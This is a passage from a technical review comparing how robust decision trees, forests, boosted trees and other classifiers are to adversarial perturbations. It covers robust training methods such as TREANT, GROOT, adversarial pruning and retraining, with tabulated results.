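Running the same attack on two models can give an unfair comparison if the attack comes closer to the optimum on one of them. Yang and colleagues ran both a black-box attack and an exact attack on 1-NN and a single tree. 1-NN looks more robust than the tree on six of the nine datasets under the black-box attack, but the tree is more robust on seven under the exact attack. On clothing classes 0 and 6, for example, the black-box attack gives an average radius of 0.140 for 1-NN and 0.134 for the tree, while the exact attack gives 0.029 and 0.079. The black-box attack therefore overstated the radius by a factor of nearly 5 for 1-NN and about 1.7 for the tree.

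Only some comparisons control for how accurate the models were before the attack. Kantchelian and colleagues did so by attacking only images that all the models labelled correctly. Hazard and colleagues counted every test case, which gave an advantage to models that were more accurate to begin with. XGBoost's accuracy lead over the single tree barely changed under their narrower attack, from 0.051 to 0.050, and grew only to 0.069 under the wider one. In these tests, boosting therefore made the trees more accurate but not much harder to fool.

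The effect of the number of features depends on the model's size. A single tree of depth five has at most 31 tests, so on 784-pixel images it would ignore at least 753 pixels. A thousand trees of depth four can have 15,000 tests, or about 19 per pixel. An L∞ attacker can change every pixel at once and cross the nearest thresholds on all of them, so the attacker has far more opportunities against a large ensemble on raw pixels than against a small tree.

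In Yang and colleagues' data, however, the number of features alone does not predict whether the tree or 1-NN has the larger average radius. The tree's average radius is about 1.5 times that of 1-NN on both two-feature datasets, between 1.5 and 2.7 times on the three with 25 features, and 0.8 times on the one with 54. The tree does worst relative to 1-NN on Australian credit, which has only 14 features.

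Tuning also differs between studies. Yang and colleagues kept their trees shallow to save computing time, while the trees in Kantchelian and colleagues' forest could grow to 22 levels. Djilani and colleagues used ordinary models tuned over 100 rounds but left the foundation models mostly at their default settings. All three teams chose the settings of their ordinary models for accuracy or speed rather than robustness, so each ranking compares particular trained models and doesn't show the best that each family can do.

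The effect of the distance metric is harder to judge from these studies, because only the digit benchmark used more than one metric on the same models. None of the comparisons shows how often the order of the classifiers reverses between distance metrics on tabular data.

### Which orderings recur

The most consistent result is that linear models resist attack better than trees of similar or higher accuracy. On the digits, this held for boosted trees and a forest under exact attacks using four distance measures. On the 27 small datasets, it held for a single tree and two boosted ensembles under both attacks. The transfer experiments on digits support this result, since the tree was the easiest model to fool. Agarwal and Ratha's attack on credit card data is the exception.

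Ensembles often outperform single trees, but this advantage is less certain. The forest's lead in Yang and colleagues' study is based on upper bounds, and most of the boosted trees' lead on the 27 datasets existed before the attack. In the tests with altered Modbus packets, a single tree detected more malicious flows on average than either ensemble.

The best evidence comparing trees with nearest neighbours favours the tree in L∞. It is the best evidence because the attacks on the tree and 1-NN were both exact, but it covers only shallow trees and data with at most 54 features. It also does not extend to the plausible regions that Hazard and colleagues used, where the ranking depended on the width of the region.

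Neither random forests nor boosted trees consistently do better. The forest did better than XGBoost on Djilani and colleagues' credit data, but worse once the transferred examples were used. It also did better on phishing data and worse on intensive care data. In the 2026 tests with Square Attack, the forest again did better on phishing data, while XGBoost did better on one set of network traffic.

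## How robust training changes the comparison

Most of the models compared so far come from standard training, which does not account for adversarial perturbations. Robust training methods build trees to withstand these perturbations and can increase the average robustness radius several times over. Some kinds of tree model gain more than others, so robust training can also change how single trees, forests and boosted trees rank in robustness.

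### Scoring a split by its worst case

The ordinary rules for growing a tree don't account for how close training cases lie to a threshold. Chen and colleagues' robust trees do, by changing how training scores each candidate threshold. Suppose an attacker can move every feature by up to ε. A training case farther than ε from a threshold stays on its own side, but a case within ε of it may end up on either side. The robust rule gives each threshold the lowest score that any placement of these uncertain cases would produce, then picks the threshold with the highest of these scores.

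For example, take six training cases with one feature, and let ε be 0.1. The cases at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60 belong to class A, and those at 0.64, 0.80 and 0.90 belong to class B. Three of the possible thresholds score as follows:

| Threshold | Cases within 0.1 | Ordinary gain | Gain under the worst placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | none | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| 0.62 | 0.60 and 0.64 | 1 | 0.082 |
| 0.72 | 0.64 and 0.80 | 0.459 | 0.191 |

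The ordinary rule picks a threshold of 0.62, which separates the classes perfectly. But an attacker can move the case at 0.60 above this threshold and the case at 0.64 below it. Each side then holds two cases of one class and one of the other, which cuts the gain to 0.082. The attacker cannot move any case across 0.40, so the robust rule picks that threshold.

A tree with one test at 0.62 classifies all six cases correctly without an attack, but only four under attack. A tree with one test at 0.40 gets five right in both situations. If that tree keeps growing, the ordinary rule would next split the right-hand group at 0.62, restoring the fragile threshold. The robust rule gives this second split a score of 0, because the attacker can push both nearby cases to the right and leave the left side empty.

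With k uncertain cases there are 2ᵏ placements, too many to check one by one. A split is uninformative when it sends the same share of each class to the left, so for trees that use information gain, Chen and colleagues look for the placement that brings the two shares as close together as possible. For boosted trees they check only four placements: the uncertain cases all stay where they are, all go left, all go right, or all swap sides.

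### TREANT, GROOT and robust boosting

*TREANT*, by Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, identifies two weaknesses in this method. The four placements may not include the most damaging one, and an attacker who sees the finished tree may prefer a different placement from the one assumed when an early split was chosen.

Their example of the second problem is a tree that predicts a number. Seven training cases have true values of −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the attacker can move only the case with value 0 across the first threshold.

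1. Ordinary training predicts −1 on the left and 2 on the right, with a total squared error of 2. If the attacker moves the case to the right, the error rises to 5.
2. TREANT chooses its predictions with this attack in mind. It predicts −1.5 and 1.6, which limits the error under attack to 3.7.
3. A further split on the right, with predictions of 1 and 2, looks like an improvement. But the attacker now does more damage by leaving the case on the left, and the error under attack is 3.75.
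4. TREANT therefore requires that the original attack remain at least as damaging as any alternative. This changes the prediction of 1 to 1.5 and lowers the error under attack to 3.

TREANT can also model attackers whose possible changes can't be described by a distance measure. The user lists the possible changes, gives each a cost, and sets a budget. In the test on census data, understating education by one level cost 20 units and adding up to $2,000 of capital gains cost 50. On credit card data, under the largest budget, a TREANT forest had an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.613 for the robust boosted trees of Chen and colleagues.

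TREANT is slow because it solves a numerical optimisation problem for every candidate split. GROOT (Vos and Verwer, 2021) avoids this by using a version of Gini impurity that accounts for the attacker. According to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025), GROOT finds the best robust split at each node with very little extra computation. Like TREANT, it produces single trees that can be combined into a forest by voting.

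Provably robust boosting, from *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, chooses each new tree to reduce the worst-case error of the sum of all the trees so far. For one-test trees it uses the exact L∞ calculation described earlier, and for deeper trees it minimises an upper bound on the error.

### Single trees catch up with ensembles

Chen and colleagues tested their rule on single trees, boosted trees and random forests. The radii below are average L∞ perturbations from an exact attack, on up to 100 test inputs for each model:

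| Data | Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Radius, ordinary | Radius, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Single tree | 94.2% | 94.8% | 0.173 | 0.463 |
| Breast cancer | Boosted trees | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Breast cancer | Forest | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.244 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes | Single tree | 74.7% | 68.8% | 0.060 | 0.203 |
| Diabetes | Boosted trees | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
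| Diabetes | Forest | 76.0% | 75.3% | 0.072 | 0.154 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | Boosted trees | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | Forest | 98.3% | 98.6% | 0.121 | 0.341 |

With ordinary training, the forest has the largest radius on all three datasets. With robust training, the single tree has the largest radius on the two datasets with single-tree results, although it is much less accurate than the ensembles on the diabetes data. On the digits, the forest's radius is almost twice that of the boosted trees with ordinary training but only 8% larger with robust training.

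The rule accounts for only L∞ perturbations, but it also helped under other distances. The average radius of the boosted trees on the digits rose from 0.721 to 1.843 in L1 and from 0.182 to 0.781 in L2. On some other datasets, robustness improved less and accuracy fell more. On cod-rna, which has eight features, the L∞ radius rose from 0.034 to 0.054 while accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%.

A larger comparison also suggests that voting adds little once the individual trees are robust. In *Cultivating Archipelago of Forests*, Żychowski, Perrault and Mańdziuk tested several methods on 20 datasets, each with an L∞ perturbation limit between 0.01 and 0.3. Their method, ICoEvoRDF, evolves ten populations of trees, each competing against a population of perturbations, and occasionally copies the best trees to neighbouring populations. It then builds the final forest from one tree per population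 and sets the voting weights by solving a game between the trees and the perturbations.

The table gives robust accuracy averaged over the 20 datasets. FPRDT grows a tree by directly minimising the number of training cases an attacker could get misclassified. CoEvoRDT is the single-population version of the evolutionary method.

| Training method | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.535 | 0.214 |
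| GROOT | 0.718 | 0.705 |
| FPRDT | 0.765 | 0.767 |
| CoEvoRDT | 0.767 | 0.771 |
| Ten populations (ICoEvoRDF) | 0.779 | 0.784 |

Among the robust methods, the forest and the single tree differ in robust accuracy by at most 0.013. The ordinary forest does far worse than the ordinary tree, and its robust accuracy is zero on four datasets. Three of those are digit tasks, where the attacker can shift every pixel by up to 0.3. Forests had larger average radii than single trees in other tests, but robust accuracy and average radius can rank models differently.

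ICoEvoRDF's lead over the strongest earlier ensemble, a boosted version of FPRDT, is also small, at 0.784 against 0.775. The lead is clearer in maximum regret, which measures how far a model's accuracy can fall below that of the best model for the same perturbed data. ICoEvoRDF averages 0.082 and boosted FPRDT averages 0.146, where lower is better.

### Removing conflicting training cases

Adversarial pruning, from Yang and colleagues, changes the training data, not the training algorithm. It removes as few examples as possible so that any two remaining examples with different labels are more than 2r apart, where r is the perturbation size the classifier should withstand. Any classifier can then be trained on the remaining examples.

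To find those cases, the method draws a line between every two cases that have different labels and lie within 2r of each other. It looks for the smallest set of cases that includes at least one end of every line. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm solves this quickly. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, but an approximate solution still separates the classes.

With r = 0.1 in the six-case example, the A case at 0.60 is within 0.2 of the B cases at 0.64 and 0.80, so removing it deletes both lines. An ordinary tree trained on the other five cases puts its threshold at 0.42, midway between 0.20 and 0.64 and close to the robust rule's 0.40.

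Pruning also gives an upper limit on the robust accuracy of any classifier. If two cases with different labels are within 2r of each other, the point halfway between them is within r of both. A classifier can give that point only one label, so an attack can make it misclassify at least one of the two cases. The share of training cases left after pruning is therefore the highest robust accuracy that any classifier can reach on the full training set.

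Yang and colleagues set r to 0.3 and measured the defence score, which is the average perturbation needed to fool the defended model divided by the average for the undefended one. A score above 1 means the defence helped. They compared pruning with the robust split rule and with retraining on adversarial examples:

| Data | Tree, retrained | Tree, robust splits | Tree, pruned data | Forest, retrained | Forest, robust splits | Forest, pruned data |
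|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 2.36 | 5.86 | 2.37 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| Breast cancer | 0.85 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 0.87 | 1.54 | 1.26 |
| Forest cover | 1.47 | 2.73 | 4.51 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 2.13 |
| Diabetes | 0.93 | 1.53 | 2.22 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 2.22 |
| Clothing, classes 0 and 6 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.57 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| Clothing, classes 3 and 5 | 0.97 | 3.03 | 2.06 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.41 |
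| Fourclass | 1.06 | 1.23 | 3.04 | 1.03 | 1.92 | 3.59 |
| Halfmoon | 1.54 | 1.98 | 2.58 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.82 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.11 | 3.97 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.26 |

Pruning helped both the tree and the forest on all nine datasets. It beat the robust split rule on six datasets for the tree and seven for the forest. The tree's scores come from exact attacks, but each forest score is a ratio of two upper bounds, so a better attack could raise or lower it.

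The gains depend on the large value of r. When r was 0.1, pruning removed few cases from most datasets, and the forest's score fell below 1 on four of them.

Pruning did not change the order of trees and nearest neighbours. The table compares a pruned tree with a pruned 1-NN classifier under exact L∞ attacks:

| Data | Training cases kept | Tree accuracy, before → after | Tree radius after | 1-NN radius after |
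|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 93% | 85.5% → 83.5% | 0.166 | 0.249 |
| Breast cancer | 98% | 93.0% → 96.5% | 0.303 | 0.193 |
| Forest cover | 71% | 71.5% → 68.0% | 0.230 | 0.289 |
| Diabetes | 67% | 71.5% → 67.0% | 0.189 | 0.164 |
| Clothing, classes 0 and 6 | 61% | 80.5% → 77.0% | 0.203 | 0.075 |
| Clothing, classes 3 and 5 | 87% | 99.5% → 94.0% | 0.237 | 0.089 |
| Fourclass | 68% | 90.0% → 68.0% | 0.416 | 0.278 |
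| Halfmoon | 57% | 95.0% → 67.0% | 0.219 | 0.161 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 86% | 97.5% → 95.5% | 0.162 | 0.097 |

The tree has the larger radius on seven datasets, the same seven as before pruning.

Some of these gains have little practical value. On the diabetes data, always predicting the more common label would get 66% of the test cases right. The pruned forest also gets 66% right, and the pruned tree gets 67%. At a perturbation size of r = 0.3, robust accuracy on the training cases cannot exceed 67%, which leaves little room to improve on always predicting the same label.

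### Training on adversarial examples

Neural networks commonly gain robustness by training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. For tree models, the results of this approach are mixed.

Yang and colleagues found that retraining helped single trees and forests on six of the nine datasets each, though no forest gained more than 19%. They conclude that retraining usually makes a classifier less robust. That is true of their experiments taken together, largely because retraining harmed nearest neighbours on eight of the nine datasets, with both k = 1 and k = 3.

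Adversarial boosting, the earlier method of Kantchelian and colleagues, searches in every round for a perturbation of each training case that fools the trees built so far. The next tree then trains on both the altered and original cases. On the digits, this made boosted trees harder to fool when perturbations were measured by L0 distance, but easier under the other three distances.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the order of training causes this. The first trees are not trained on the later adversarial examples, and they remain in the finished ensemble as weak points. A neural network avoids this problem because each round of training can adjust the whole model. The type of perturbation may matter too, since the added training examples had drastic changes to a few pixels rather than slight changes to many.

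Adversarial boosting does better when the attacks in training match those in the test. Calzavara and colleagues trained it on the most damaging changes their cost rules allowed, which they found by exhaustive search. It then had a higher AUC than the robust boosted trees in 12 of 14 combinations of dataset and budget, although a TREANT forest beat it in 12 of 14.

#### Retraining against Square Attack

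In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey retrained random forests and XGBoost on examples from Square Attack. They perturbed training cases by up to 0.3, added enough of them to enlarge the training set by a quarter, and trained each model again. The table shows the Robustness Index, which is accuracy averaged over perturbation sizes, under a new run of Square Attack:

| Data | Model | Before | After | Change in ordinary accuracy |
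|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Forest | 0.769 | 0.720 | −0.004 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.372 | 0.755 | −0.001 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Forest | 0.184 | 0.340 | −0.007 |

On the phishing data, retraining turned a large lead for the forest into a small lead for XGBoost. The forest's decline is less certain than XGBoost's gain, because each result comes from one run and the forest's score before retraining differed by 0.024 between two measurements. Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that perturbations of 0.3 were too large for a forest that was already fairly robust.

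XGBoost may have improved because many of its thresholds were very close to recorded values and the altered cases pushed them farther away. Rajhans and Khawarey did not examine the thresholds, and they attribute the gain to a smoother division of the input space after retraining.

On UNSW-NB15, XGBoost's index rose by 0.075 under Square Attack, which was used in training. It also rose by 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump, so the gain in robustness extended to other attacks. The random forest remained weak on this dataset. Its accuracy at a perturbation of 0.167 rose from almost zero to 32%, but at 0.3 it was only 7%.

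### What robustness costs

The loss of ordinary accuracy depends mostly on the perturbation size. Pruning with r = 0.3 lowered a single tree's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points on average over the nine datasets. Gerlach and colleagues saw much smaller losses with smaller perturbations. They searched for a size that would fool an ordinary forest on about 10% of the inputs it got right, then tuned every model for both ordinary and robust accuracy. Two of their six datasets were ionosphere, with radar readings and a perturbation of 0.04, and a large set of payments for fraud detection, with a perturbation of 0.00015:

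| Model | Ionosphere, accuracy | Ionosphere, robust accuracy | Ionosphere, training time | Fraud, accuracy | Fraud, robust accuracy | Fraud, training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 92% | 83% | 0.15 s | 77% | 10% | 0.32 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 85% | 80% | 0.19 s | 76% | 3% | 2.2 s |
| GROOT forest | 94% | 92% | 0.53 s | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s |
| Forest, rule of Chen and colleagues | 94% | 88% | 0.28 s | 76% | 73% | 2.2 s |
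| Boosted trees, rule of Chen and colleagues | 91% | 80% | 0.29 s | 74% | 41% | 3.1 s |
| Provably robust boosting | 92% | 90% | 36 s | 78% | 78% | 47 min |
| TREANT forest | 91% | 88% | 48 min | – | – | – |

GROOT forests lost no accuracy on either dataset and took seconds to train. Provably robust boosting gave similar robustness but took about a thousand times longer on the fraud data, and TREANT did not finish on that dataset within the 48 hours allowed for training, tuning and verification.

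The large improvement in the fraud results is measured from an odd baseline. The perturbation should have fooled the ordinary forest on about 10% of the inputs it got right, but it fooled the forest on 87% of them. Robust training made much less difference on some other datasets. On Adult, a set of census records, an ordinary forest tuned for robustness reached 84%, the same as GROOT and one point below the best methods.

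Verifying a robustly trained model can take longer than training it. GROOT forests and forests trained with Chen and colleagues' rule took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, whereas provably robust boosting was about ten times faster to verify than to train. This matters because tuning for robustness involves verifying many candidate models.

Evolving a forest takes even longer. ICoEvoRDF took 6,845 seconds in total to train one model for each of the 20 datasets, compared with 246 seconds for single FPRDT trees. Running the ten populations in parallel cut this to 792 seconds. The evolved forests had an average robust accuracy of 0.784, compared with 0.765 for the single trees.

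### Hardened trees and hardened neural networks

A fair comparison would train both kinds of model to resist the same perturbations and then test them with equally strong attacks. Provably robust boosting comes close to this on images, because researchers can prove upper limits on the error of both kinds of model instead of relying on attacks. Its boosted trees had a robust error of at most 12.5% on handwritten digits with L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. Andriushchenko and Hein describe their results as competitive with those of convolutional networks trained for provable robustness.

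The evidence on security data is weaker. Rajhans and Khawarey also retrained their small neural network, using FGSM examples with perturbations of 0.05. Its Robustness Index rose by roughly 0.08 to 0.12, while its ordinary accuracy fell by 2% to 4%. On the phishing data, the retrained network scores about 0.7, close to the retrained forest and XGBoost. On UNSW-NB15, it remains far ahead of both, at nearly 0.8, compared with 0.340 for the forest and about 0.37 for XGBoost.

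But the network was attacked with FGSM and the trees with Square Attack, and the network's training examples had much smaller perturbations. The network's lead on UNSW-NB15 may therefore be partly due to a weaker attack.

None of these experiments includes a robustly trained kernel machine. The support vector machine in Kantchelian and colleagues' digit benchmark was trained in the ordinary way, so its high scores don't show whether a robustly trained one would beat robustly trained trees.
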